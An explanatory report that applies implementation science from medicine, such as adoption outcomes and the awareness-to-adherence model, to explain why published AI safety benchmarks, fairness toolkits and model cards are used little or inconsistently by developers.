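# Why published AI safety tools often go unused, and what implementation science says about it

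## What implementation science studies, and what counts as using a safety tool

An AI safety tool is anything that researchers, companies or governments publish to help developers make AI systems safer or check how safe they are. Examples include sets of test questions, software, forms to fill in and training methods for models. Developers use some of these tools routinely but ignore many others, and they often use the ones they adopt in ways the designers did not intend. Medicine has had the same problem for much longer. Clinicians adopt well-supported treatments and guidelines late, in part or not at all. Implementation science is the research field that studies why this happens and what helps.

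StrongREJECT is an example of a safety tool with few visible users. This benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests when a user tries to get round its refusals. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the yearly AI Index, found that almost all leading developers report scores on ability benchmarks, such as MMLU for exam-style questions and SWE-bench for software repair, but few report scores on safety or fairness benchmarks. According to the trade site AI News, most cells in the index's table of safety and fairness benchmarks are empty. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a StrongREJECT score in the table, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the benchmarks. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, had already found that model releases use a small fraction of what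 is available.

An empty cell means that a developer published no StrongREJECT score. The developer may have run the test and kept the result private, run a similar test of its own, or never looked at StrongREJECT. We need to define "use" before we can explain why developers leave published safety tools unused or use them badly, and before we can judge how much of what medicine has learned about the problem applies to them.

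### The tools and the people they are for

Safety tools include benchmarks and other test datasets, software toolkits, and metrics. Microsoft's Fairlearn, for example, is a toolkit that measures differences in a model's results between groups of people and offers ways to reduce them. "Equal opportunity" is a metric that a lending model satisfies if, among applicants who would repay, it approves the same share in every group.

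Documentation templates give developers a standard form to fill in. The best known is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is a short document stating a model's intended use, test results and limits. Risk frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, apply to the whole organisation. Safety techniques change the model itself. Differential privacy, for example, adds calibrated random noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one person in the data.

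Most of these examples appear in the literature that Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed: 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. ("Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety.)

Two groups of companies are supposed to use the tools. A handful train large models, and many more build products on models that others trained. The second group depends on what the first group did and wrote down, so it reads the model cards that the first group fills in. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than 50%. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the safety section often includes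 a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but no test procedure or observed failure, so a firm that downloads the model and builds on it cannot tell which of the model's safety behaviour it has inherited from upstream.

### Late treatments and the figure of 17 years

*Models, frameworks and theories in the implementation of programs* (2023) traces implementation science to the 1990s and the rise of evidence-based medicine. Publishing evidence that a treatment worked had not been enough to bring it into use, though researchers had more or less assumed it would be. Nilsen (2015), in *Making sense of implementation theories, models and frameworks*, defines the field as the scientific study of methods for getting research findings into routine practice. Its early work was not very scientific. Nilsen cites one critic who called it "an expensive version of trial-and-error", and a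 review in which only 10% of studies included an explicit reason for the method used to promote a guideline.

The field's most repeated number is 17 years, the time research supposedly takes to reach patients. It comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000). For nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye examinations for diabetics, Balas and Boren divided the current rate of use by the number of years since the procedure's landmark trial. The average was 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure would take 50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years to go from zero to 50% use, and the wait before publication brings the total to about 17.

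This is a rough calculation. It assumes that use rises in a straight line, and it stops at 50%, a threshold that Balas and Boren themselves doubted was high enough to count as success. The average also combines very different rates. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached 20% use after 18 years, or 1.1 percentage points a year, while cholesterol screening had reached 65% after 11 years, or 5.9 points a year. At those rates, the drugs would take 45 years to reach 50% use, and screening would take between eight and nine.

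In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) looked for better evidence and found 23 papers that quantified some delay in health research. Few were comparable. Some measured the time from ethics approval to publication, others from laboratory synthesis to a drug's licence, and only one, Balas and Boren's, measured the time to use in practice. Its total of 17 years used the low end of a 6-to-13-year estimate for one stage; the high end would make the total 23 years. Two other works also arrived at 17 years but measured quite different parts of the process. Morris and colleagues suspected that the agreement might be partly an artefact, since citation indexes and people's memories reach back only about that far.

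People kept citing the number anyway. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential report on American health care, gave the delay as "about 15 to 20 years", citing Balas and Boren. In 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* dated the figure's recent popularity to the review by Morris and colleagues, which had questioned the figure.

The simpler finding, that uptake is slow, has held up better. Sixteen years after the landmark trial, 38% of diabetics were getting the yearly eye examination. But slow uptake is not always harmful. For example, slower uptake would have been better for lidocaine, which Morris and colleagues say doctors gave to heart attack patients as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

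IBM released its fairness toolkit AIF360 in 2018, and Deng and colleagues found regular use of such toolkits in studies from 2023 onwards. That gap of five years cannot meaningfully be compared with medicine's 17, for the reason that Morris and colleagues gave. Some interviewees saying that they use a toolkit is a far easier threshold to reach than half of all eligible patients receiving a treatment.

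### Determinants, outcomes and strategies

Implementation science has so many frameworks that some researchers complain about the difficulty of choosing one, as Nilsen notes. Three kinds matter here. The first lists determinants, the factors that help or hinder use. The second defines outcomes, so that "success" means the same thing in different studies. The third classifies implementation strategies, the actions people take to increase use.

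The standard list of determinants is the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, which dates from 2009. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, revised it into 48 factors, some with subdivisions, under five domains. For a company deciding about a safety benchmark the domains would look like this:

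- The innovation is the benchmark itself: whether good evidence supports it, how complicated it is, what it costs, whether a team can try it on a small scale first.
- The outer setting is everything around the company that bears on the decision, such as laws, customers, funders and competitors.
- The inner setting is the company, with its workflows, its incentives and the priority it gives to testing over shipping.
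- Individuals are the people involved, from the executive who approves the work to the engineer who runs the test. Each needs the capability, the opportunity and the motivation to do their part.
- The implementation process is how the company goes about it: who plans, who adapts the benchmark to local needs, who checks whether it is working.

The framework is a checklist. It does not show how one factor affects another or which matters most, and its users seem to find it hard to use. In the survey by Damschroder and colleagues, 58% of respondents thought it at least partly more complicated than necessary, and 16% thought it easy for people outside the research field to use. More than 80% had used it to collect or analyse data, while 32% had used it to design a strategy.

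The usual reference for strategies is a list of 73 from a project called Expert Recommendations for Implementing Change. Damschroder and colleagues insist on keeping strategies separate from the innovation, and their test is that the innovation is what continues after the implementation work has ended. A benchmark that runs on every new model is an innovation, and the workshop that taught engineers to run it is a strategy. People easily confuse the two, and then they can't tell whether a disappointing result came from a poor benchmark or a poor workshop.

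Suppose a study looks at engineers who pick fairness metrics that don't suit their product because they don't know what the metrics mean. Their lack of knowledge is the determinant, a training course on the metrics is the strategy, and the share of tests run with a suitable metric is the outcome.

### Eight outcomes

The most widely used set of outcomes comes from a 2011 paper by Enola Proctor and colleagues, who wanted to distinguish treatments that don't work from good treatments that clinicians never properly delivered, since the two failures can look alike. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) restates the definitions of the eight outcomes. For each one, the right-hand column below lists something that an observer with access to a company could check about a safety tool.

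| Outcome | Meaning | Observable fact about an AI safety tool |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | The people concerned find it agreeable or satisfactory | Share of engineers who rate the tool satisfactory after trying it |
| Adoption | The intention, decision or first action to use it | Date of the tool's first run on one of the company's models |
| Appropriateness | It seems to fit the setting or the problem | Share of product teams who judge that the test items resemble what their users do |
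| Cost | The financial impact of bringing it into use | Staff hours and computing bills up to the first complete run |
| Feasibility | People can actually carry it out in that setting | Whether an engineer can install it and finish a run on the company's own systems |
| Fidelity | Actual use matches what the designers intended | Share of runs with the full item set and the original scoring rule |
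| Penetration | The share of eligible cases that it reaches | Share of the company's model releases tested with it |
| Sustainability, or sustainment | It stays in place as part of stable operations | Whether it still runs two years after the person who introduced it has left |

Researchers usually assess acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility by asking people what they think. Adoption, fidelity and penetration depend on what people do, which is harder to measure. Studies tend to focus on the outcomes that are easier to measure. Of the 400 studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed, 52% examined acceptability, 39% fidelity, 16% penetration, 16% sustainability and 8% cost. The reviewers also found little progress in testing which strategies improve which outcomes, although practitioners would want to know this.

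Research on AI developers leans the same way, perhaps more strongly. Interviews supplied the evidence in 106 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. This is a little odd, because software leaves records. A company could measure a benchmark's penetration from its own release logs, while most hospitals can't do the same for a guideline. Outsiders rarely see those logs, so they count published scores or ask people.

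### Five ways to be unused

A company may have a good reason not to use a safety tool. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI provider's framework as saying that few public benchmarks directly target the most serious risks and that others would need reworking first. For instance, MBPP measures whether a model can write code and would need changes before it could detect malicious code. Such a tool scores low on what Proctor calls appropriateness, and a company is right not to use it.

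Where the tool does suit the job, "unused" can still describe five different situations.

- Nobody at the company ever decided to try it. Before 2022, according to Deng and colleagues, researchers often met practitioners who had never heard of the fairness toolkits they were being asked about. This is a failure of adoption.
- Somebody tried it and could not get it to run, or could not get hold of the data it needs. The company wanted the tool, and feasibility was the obstacle.
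- One team uses it and the other nine don't. Adoption has happened, and penetration is low.
- The tool runs, but the results don't mean what people take them to mean. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. Fidelity is the problem here, and it is the hardest of the five to see from outside, because the company looks like a user in any count.
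- It ran for a year and then stopped, because the engineer who cared about it changed jobs or the next model needed a different setup. That is a failure of sustainment.

The remedies have little in common. Publicity might help a company that has never heard of a tool, but not one whose engineers spent a week failing to install it. Training might improve fidelity, but it won't keep a test in use after its funding ends.

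The choice of outcome also changes the numbers a good deal. Suppose a company released ten models last year, ran a safety benchmark on three of them, and used the full item set and original scoring rule on one. In a survey, the company would truthfully answer that it uses the benchmark. Counting releases in its log would give a penetration of 30%, and checking each run against the designers' instructions would put faithful use at 10%.

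## The steps between hearing of a guideline and following it

Several things normally have to happen between the publication of a guideline and a doctor's regular use of it. Donald Pathman and colleagues put them in order in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (1996). A doctor first becomes aware of the guideline, then agrees with it, then decides to adopt it, and finally adheres to it, which means following it regularly with the patients it applies to. (Adherence in this sense is close to what Proctor calls penetration.)

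Pathman and colleagues tested the model on two American vaccine recommendations, one to give all infants the hepatitis B vaccine and the other to use a newer, acellular whooping cough vaccine for a child's fourth and fifth doses. They mailed questionnaires to 3,014 family doctors and paediatricians in nine states, and 66% replied.

| Step | Hepatitis B | Whooping cough |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 98.4% | 89.8% |
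| Agreed | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Adopted | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Adhered | 30.1% | 35.2% |

About a third of doctors ended up following each recommendation, but the losses came at different steps, which the bottom row alone doesn't show. For hepatitis B, most of the loss came at the last step, where adherence was 48 percentage points below adoption. For whooping cough, the share of doctors fell 23 points between awareness and agreement, another 20 between agreement and adoption, and only 11 between adoption and adherence.

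Roughly nine in ten doctors gave answers that fitted the model at every step. The main exception was the hepatitis B recommendation, which more doctors had adopted than agreed with (see table); 11% had adopted it without agreeing. Because the survey questioned each doctor only once, it shows that their answers were consistent with the order of the steps, but not that they moved through the steps in that order.

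### Where clinicians drop out

Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, found 11 studies that had measured these steps, covering 29 recommendations. Clinicians dropped out at every step. Median adherence was 34% according to the review's abstract. Almazrou, Alfaifi and colleagues (2020), in *Barriers to and Facilitators of Adherence to Clinical Practice Guidelines*, cite the same review for a median of 36%, with adherence between 30% and 56% for the middle half of the recommendations. On either figure, about two in three clinicians did not regularly follow a typical recommendation.

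Where doctors dropped out depended on the kind of advice. For drug recommendations, awareness was high and the biggest loss came between adoption and adherence, meaning doctors had decided to prescribe the drug but didn't do so regularly. For recommendations about managing a condition, the biggest loss came between awareness and agreement, meaning doctors had heard the advice but didn't accept it. An on-screen reminder might help a doctor who forgets to prescribe, but it would probably just annoy one who thinks the advice is wrong. Eleven studies are not many to divide by type of advice, so these patterns are better treated as a warning against assuming that doctors usually drop out at the same step than as a rule about drugs.

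In a survey of Indonesian general practitioners, more knew of a diabetes guideline's recommendations than followed them. For *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines*, Widyahening, van der Graaf and colleagues (2014) surveyed 399 GPs at a national conference about seven recommendations in a guideline that had existed, in successive versions, since 1993. Awareness ranged from 66% to 91% across the recommendations, agreement from 41% to 87%, adoption from 48% to 68%, and adherence from 2% to 45%.

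Of the 383 GPs who answered a separate question about the guideline as a whole, 340 knew it existed. But 138 of those had never had a copy, 78 had a copy they had never read, and the other 124 had read and used it. Similarly, many engineers could easily recognise the name of a well-known safety benchmark from papers and launch announcements without having opened the test items.

The 2% figure is for screening patients with risk factors for diabetes, and it uses a strict definition of adherence. A GP had to apply the recommendation more than half the time and describe a system for promoting or monitoring its use, so one who screened every such patient from memory would not have counted. Widyahening and colleagues think actual screening was also poor, since most of the GPs either waited until a patient had several risk factors or had no way of identifying the patients to screen.

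Two of the seven recommendations also broke the expected order, with more GPs adopting them than agreeing with them, apparently because of convenience or supply. One was to confirm diabetes with a single blood test, taken at any time of day, when the patient has the classic symptoms. Most GPs thought tests after fasting and after a meal were more appropriate, but they used the single test because it is easier to do. The other was to start patients of normal or low weight on sulfonylurea, an older type of drug. International advice favoured metformin, but Indonesian primary health centres often didn't stock it.

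### Why they drop out

The four steps show where doctors stop on the way to following a guideline, but not why. Two years later, *Adopting Immunization Recommendations* (Freed, Pathman and colleagues, 1998) tried to explain this by adding two groups of influences that speed up or slow down a doctor's movement between steps. The first is features of the practice where the doctor works, and the second is features of the information the doctor receives.

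The classification that later researchers took up most widely came from Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999), in *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*. They reviewed 76 articles containing 120 surveys and sorted the barriers into seven kinds under three headings:

- Knowledge: the doctor has not heard of the guideline, or has heard of it but doesn't know what is in it.
- Attitudes: the doctor disagrees with it, doubts their own ability to carry it out, doubts that it will help the patient, or can't break an old habit.
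- Behaviour: something external gets in the way, such as a patient who refuses, a confusing or contradictory guideline, or a lack of time, staff or money.

Most of this also applies to a fairness toolkit. An engineer may know the toolkit's name but not which metrics it contains. They may doubt that they could choose the right metric, or that a better score would make the product fairer. Even an engineer without these doubts may lack the data to run the toolkit.

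The barriers researchers found depended largely on which ones they asked about. Of the 120 surveys, 70 asked about only one kind of barrier, and none asked about more than five of the seven kinds. Only three surveys measured both whether doctors had heard of a guideline and whether they knew its contents. In all three, not knowing the contents was more common than not having heard of the guideline. The size of each barrier also varied widely. The share of doctors who had not heard of a guideline ranged from 1% to 84%, and the share who disagreed with one ranged from 1% to 91%. Because of this variation, an average ranking of barriers would be of little use to anyone promoting a particular guideline.

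Even a single guideline can be too large a unit. Lugtenberg, Zegers-van Schaick and colleagues (2009), in *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?*, held six focus groups with 30 Dutch GPs and went through 56 key recommendations from 12 national guidelines. The Dutch college of GPs promotes its guidelines heavily, with two-page summaries, electronic tools and training courses, and the GPs generally knew that the guidelines existed. They still raised barriers of many kinds:

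| Barrier | Share of the 56 recommendations |
|---|---|
| GPs disagreed with the recommendation | 68% |
| Working environment, such as how practices and out-of-hours services operate | 52% |
| GPs did not know the specific content | 46% |
| Recommendation unclear, out of date or too complex | 43% |

Each recommendation had its own combination of barriers. GPs often knew part of a recommendation but not the drug dose. Sometimes they objected that the advice did not suit patients with several illnesses. One recommended test for urinary infections was hard to use in an out-of-hours service.

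The percentages count recommendations for which the discussion brought up a barrier, not doctors who held a view, and the two measures can differ greatly. *Perceived adherence and associated barriers to the national atopic dermatitis guideline*, a later Dutch survey on eczema, asked GPs which barriers applied to each recommendation. On average, only 6.6% said they disagreed with the content, while 65.6% pointed to patients' behaviour. The survey still supports the main finding of Lugtenberg and colleagues. Within that one guideline, the adherence that GPs reported ranged from 43.7% for explaining how to apply steroid creams to 98.1% for using moisturisers.

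AI risk frameworks contain many separate recommendations too. A company that says it follows NIST's framework might carry out some parts on every product, disagree with others and have nobody qualified to do the rest. Recording only whether the company follows the framework would hide these differences, and anyone trying to improve matters wouldn't know where to start.

### What publicity can and cannot do

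A hypothetical example shows why it matters at which step teams drop out. Suppose 90% of development teams know about a safety tool, 70% of those agree with it, 60% of those who agree try it, and 60% of those who try it use it regularly. Then about 23% of all teams use it regularly (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.227). The table compares two ways of raising that share.

| Share of all teams | Know it | Agree | Try it | Use it regularly |
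|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 63% | 38% | 23% |
| Every team knows it | 100% | 70% | 42% | 25% |
| 90% of those who try it keep using it | 90% | 63% | 38% | 34% |

A perfect publicity campaign would raise the final figure by about two and a half percentage points, while making the tool easier to keep using would raise it by more than eleven. Because the rates multiply, raising any one of them from 60% to 90% increases the final figure by half, while raising one from 90% to 100% increases it by only a ninth. Fixing any single step completely would still leave this tool's final figure at 38% or less.

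The vaccine survey gives a similar result with real data. If every doctor had known about the whooping cough recommendation, and the newly informed had followed it at the same rate as those who already knew, adherence would have risen from 35% to about 39%. For hepatitis B, it would have risen by half a percentage point. These estimates probably overstate what publicity can achieve, since the last doctors to hear of a recommendation may well be the ones least interested in it.

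Publicity looks much more useful when few people know about a tool. If only 20% of teams knew about the invented tool, about 5% would use it regularly, and making every team aware of it could multiply that by five. According to *Specialist LINK and primary care network clinical pathways*, 55% of Calgary's family doctors had heard of a set of local instructions for managing and referring patients, and about 82% of those doctors said they used them. Lack of awareness was the main obstacle there, so telling the other 45% was the obvious thing to do. The same may have been true of the fairness toolkits that, according to Deng and colleagues, many practitioners had never heard of before 2022.

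Occasionally, publication is nearly enough to get a guideline used. In *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden*, 76% of respondents said they regularly used a guideline that its developers had published without any further campaign. The study suggests this was partly because Scandinavia had no other validated guideline, and because this one appeared in the most common national medical journal and on the website that doctors used most. A new AI safety benchmark rarely has either advantage, because it usually competes with many others and AI developers have no single place where they all look.

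*Evaluation of a tailored, multi-component intervention*, a non-randomised trial, comes closer to testing the effect of greater awareness. It compared a control group with physiotherapists who were offered a programme that included a seminar. Afterwards, 59% of those offered the programme knew that guidelines existed, against 44% of the control group, and 40% against 16% knew where to find them. 55% used guidelines frequently, against 48% of the control group, a difference that chance could explain, though the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Frequent use was 63% among those who attended the seminar, but people who attend a seminar on guidelines may have been going to use them anyway. The trial shows that a clear rise in awareness can come with a much smaller change in use. This fits what a surgeon told the researchers in *User perceptions of surgical antimicrobial prophylaxis guidelines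 in orthopaedic surgery*: "we're aware of them, but we don't necessarily use them."

### Problems with the model

People can follow a guideline without passing through the earlier steps, like the doctors who adopted a vaccine recommendation they disagreed with. *Barriers and facilitators of adherence to clinical practice guidelines in Germany* (Shehu, Kugler and colleagues, 2024) describes Australian research on antibiotics for pneumonia, in which senior doctors largely directed what junior doctors prescribed. A junior doctor in that position could follow a guideline without ever having heard of it, and so could an engineer whose company runs a safety test automatically before every release. Cabana and colleagues accepted that behaviour can change while knowledge and attitudes stay the same, but thought such changes would probably last less well. That seems plausible for a doctor who follows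 a senior colleague's orders and then moves to another hospital. It is less obvious for an automatic test, which keeps running until somebody removes it.

The four-step model also leaves out some steps. *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* describes a "leaky pipe" with seven steps, in which clinicians must, among other things, be confident that they can deliver the treatment and remember to consider it at the right moment. Both steps matter for safety tools, because without them a team that can't get a benchmark to run would look the same as a team that forgets about it in the week before a launch.

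Most of the adherence figures come from clinicians describing their own behaviour, and people tend to overrate themselves. Dutch GPs in *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence* put their average adherence at 77%. Lugtenberg and colleagues cite research in which Dutch GPs prescribed according to the national guidelines in only about two-thirds of cases. The two figures cover different recommendations, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how much self-reports overstate adherence. But according to Almazrou and colleagues, the median in the review by Mickan and colleagues also rests on self-reports, so true adherence may have been below a third. Measurements can also understate adherence. *Beyond the threshold* points out that a doctor may consult a guideline, correctly decide that it doesn't apply to the patient, and then appear to have ignored it.

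The model assumes that one person goes through all four steps, which is the hardest problem in applying it to AI. That assumption is already doubtful in hospitals. Ciro Correa, Lugo-Agudelo and colleagues (2020), in *Individual, health system, and contextual barriers and facilitators*, combined 25 reviews and found that barriers included lack of authority and nurses' uncertainty about whether to use a guideline when the doctors disagreed about it. In a company, the person who agrees with a tool is often not the person who decides whether to use it. An engineer may know a benchmark well and want to run it, while the manager who sets the release date has never heard of it. A survey of engineers would then show high awareness, high agreement and a sudden drop at adoption, and trying harder to persuade the engineers would change nothing.

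## How many published safety tools developers use

*SafetyPrompts* reviews one kind of safety tool, text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, and identifies 144 that anyone could download. It also finds that developers reported results on 14 of these datasets in the release documents of 29 leading models.

Developers probably ignored somewhat fewer than the nine in ten datasets this result implies, and studies of other tools at other companies report rising use. Estimates of use depend heavily on which tools and companies are studied and what counts as evidence.

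### Open datasets in 29 model releases

The reviewers began with 44 datasets, which they listed on a public website in January 2024. Other people suggested 51 more, and the references in the papers for those 95 led to another 49. For models, the reviewers took the top 50 entries on 25 July 2024 from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. These entries came from 29 releases, all by companies. The reviewers looked for safety results in each release's technical report, blog post or model card.

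Thirteen of the 29 releases had no safety results. One of them was OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list, whose launch post mentioned safety measures but gave no test figures. Of the 16 releases that did report results, 11 used data the developer had not disclosed, and three of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) reported nothing else. That leaves 13 releases with a result on at least one open dataset, so the median release had no open-dataset results.

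Six of the 14 datasets appeared in only one release each. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, was the most common, appearing in eight releases, although developers often presented it as a test of ability rather than safety. BBQ, which tests for social bias in answering questions, appeared in six, and three other datasets appeared in three each. All five dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two-thirds of the datasets in the catalogue came out in 2023 or later. Two of the five, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, test a model by having it continue a piece of text, which was sensible for the models of 2020 but isn't how most people use a chatbot.

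### Why 14 out of 144 understates use

The catalogue runs to 17 December 2024, nearly five months after the reviewers chose which models to review, so it includes datasets that none of those developers could have used when they released their models.

| Year | Datasets published | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 9 | 9 |
| 2021 | 16 | 25 |
| 2022 | 17 | 42 |
| 2023 | 43 | 85 |
| 2024 | 59 | 144 |

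Fourteen datasets are 10% of the 144, but 16% of the 85 that existed by the end of 2023. The right share for July 2024 is between the two, because some of that year's datasets came out in time for the summer's model releases. Even 85 is too many for older models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in March 2023, when not many more than 42 of the datasets existed.

Developers can also use a dataset without reporting a score under its name. Researchers built 112 of the 144 datasets purely for evaluation, and the other 32 at least partly for other purposes, such as training. A developer who trained a model on one of those 32 would have no score to report. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones, so a developer who ran a new dataset may well have been running items from an older one too. The reviewers also checked nine popular collections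 of benchmarks, which developers and outside testers run as a package. The collections included 26 of the open datasets, but 17 of those appeared in only one collection.

A higher share might not be better, either. Many of these datasets overlap in what they test, and comparing models requires developers to run the same few tests. Fourteen datasets would be plenty if every release reported results on the same 14. But the most popular one appeared in only 8 of 29 releases, and this lack of agreement seems a more serious problem than the 130 datasets that no release mentioned. The reviewers also called for more standardised testing.

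### Models released in 2025

The *SafetyPrompts* count is now more than two years old, and developers have since replaced most of the models in it. The nearest recent equivalent is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which lists seven models from seven developers, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, against nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks. The developers had reported five of the 63 possible results, compared with 36 results for nine ability benchmarks.

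The two counts don't show whether reporting has got better or worse since 2024, because their methods differ. The *SafetyPrompts* reviewers recorded any open dataset that a release mentioned. The index counts only results on a fixed list of nine benchmarks, which leaves out TruthfulQA, the most popular in 2024. Five out of 63 is therefore good evidence that developers have not settled on these nine benchmarks as a common standard, but weak evidence of how much safety testing they do. Stanford HAI notes that the companies also run internal tests but rarely disclose them in a form that allows comparison.

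Changes in how much developers disclose make such counts even harder to interpret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. When developers disclose less overall, the number of published safety scores can fall even if they run the same tests as before.

### Toolkits in company interviews

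Research based on talking to practitioners is more encouraging. In the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, fairness toolkits were little known before 2022 but regularly used from 2023. Researchers in the older studies often brought the toolkit themselves and asked practitioners to try it or comment on it, while participants in the newer ones described how they had adapted toolkits to their own work.

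The same shift has occurred with other kinds of tool. Practitioners now customise SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's decision, so that the explanations suit their readers. Earlier studies found that teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work, but a 2024 study found data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items to fit their workflows. Several recent studies report companies building NIST's risk framework into their procedures.

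Many studies agree, but we can't calculate a rate of use from them. The interview studies had an average of 27 participants, and only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. Companies have also created specialist jobs in responsible AI, and several of the recent studies interviewed these specialists. A fairness specialist is much more likely to know Fairlearn than an engineer picked at random, so some of the apparent growth may come from researchers interviewing more specialists.

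One study avoids this problem because the same 26 practitioners gave interviews in both 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which can't be a result of choosing different people. This is evidence of a change in awareness and attitudes, but not of greater toolkit use. A business survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey also fits the trend. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of companies with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%, and in 2025 a third of respondents named NIST's framework as an influence on their practice. However, a framework can influence a company that applies little of it, and the survey had no respondents in China.

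### How both findings can be true

The interviews and the release documents cover different tools. Fairlearn suits a model that scores loan applications, while the *SafetyPrompts* datasets mostly consist of questions and instructions for a chatbot. A data scientist who uses Fairlearn every week may therefore have no need for the *SafetyPrompts* datasets.

The companies differ too. The *SafetyPrompts* count covers only developers of leading language models, while the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed include people at banks, insurers, retailers and healthcare companies, few of which would publish a release document.

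The biggest difference between the two methods is probably what they count as use. Suppose a bank runs Fairlearn on every new credit model, an AI company runs BBQ every week, and both keep the results to themselves. If one of the bank's data scientists gives an interview, the bank becomes evidence that companies are adopting toolkits. A count of release documents would treat the AI company as a non-user, even though it behaves the same way.

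Each finding is evidence only about the tools and companies it came from, so the interviews don't show that developers of large language models have begun to use the neglected datasets, and the empty cells in Stanford HAI's table don't show that fairness toolkits have failed.

### Developers who build on other people's models

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studied developers who build products on existing models. It used 16 interviews, a survey of 86 developers and 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

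The developers were generally well aware of the risks, from leaks of private data to invented facts. They did much less to address them when preparing a project and choosing a model, which is when a model card or a published safety score would be most useful. Their testing ranged from trying a few examples at random to running automatic measurements on live data and having people check the results.

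In the survey, 85% agreed that gaps in evaluation methods and benchmarks made their work harder. One interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." This is odd, because researchers had published well over a hundred safety datasets by then. The developers may not have heard of them, or may have looked and found nothing suitable. Another interviewee suggested the second explanation, describing public benchmarks that did not match the project's subject matter. Language could also cause a mismatch, since 113 of the 144 datasets in *SafetyPrompts* are only in English. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because its questions covered general difficulties rather than particular tools.

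The developers also complained about poor documentation of models and datasets. This difficulty scored 4.26 on a five-point scale of agreement, tied with a shortage of staff for the highest score.

Gao and colleagues had trouble finding people to interview, as researchers in this field usually do. They contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Seventeen agreed to an interview and 13 turned up. The researchers recruited five more participants from their own contacts, and two of the 18 interviews yielded nothing useful. The survey respondents came from a paid online panel, and about half had built five or fewer AI-based products. People willing to spend an hour discussing AI safety are probably more careful than average, so ordinary practice may be weaker than the interviews suggest.

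More than half of the incident reports involved unreliable behaviour by a model, and 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, or too much trust in the system. But the reports can't show whether the developers had used any safety tool beforehand. Tool use can't be inferred from whether a company appears in the database, because a company could run every benchmark in the catalogue and still appear there, and most companies that run none never will.

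### Model cards on Hugging Face

Model cards are easier to count than benchmark runs, because developers publish them alongside their models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022 and found that 32,111 of them (43%) had a card. But those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The 43% reflects the practice of everyone who uploads models, including many whose models hardly anyone downloads.

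Having a card says little about what is in it. The researchers used keywords to detect which of the standard sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Together, these figures mean that only about 7.5% of all models had a card with a section on limitations (0.43 × 0.174). Developers described how they had trained a model much more often than they described its limitations. This gap widened over time as the share of cards with a training section rose and the share with a limitations section fell. Model-building software automatically wrote 85% of the few sections on environmental impact.

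*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), the journal version of the study, applies a stricter test and finds that 20% of cards for the 100 most downloaded models contained every recommended section. If fidelity means filling in the card as its designers intended, fidelity was low among these models.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that, by January 2026, 498 of the 500 most downloaded models had a card and 376 (75%) had some safety-specific content. That share is not comparable with the 39% that had a limitations section in 2022, because it counts any card with a safety-related keyword, which could appear in a one-line warning. *AI Transparency Atlas* found that roughly 60% of the cards it covered included a statement of the uses a model is not meant for.

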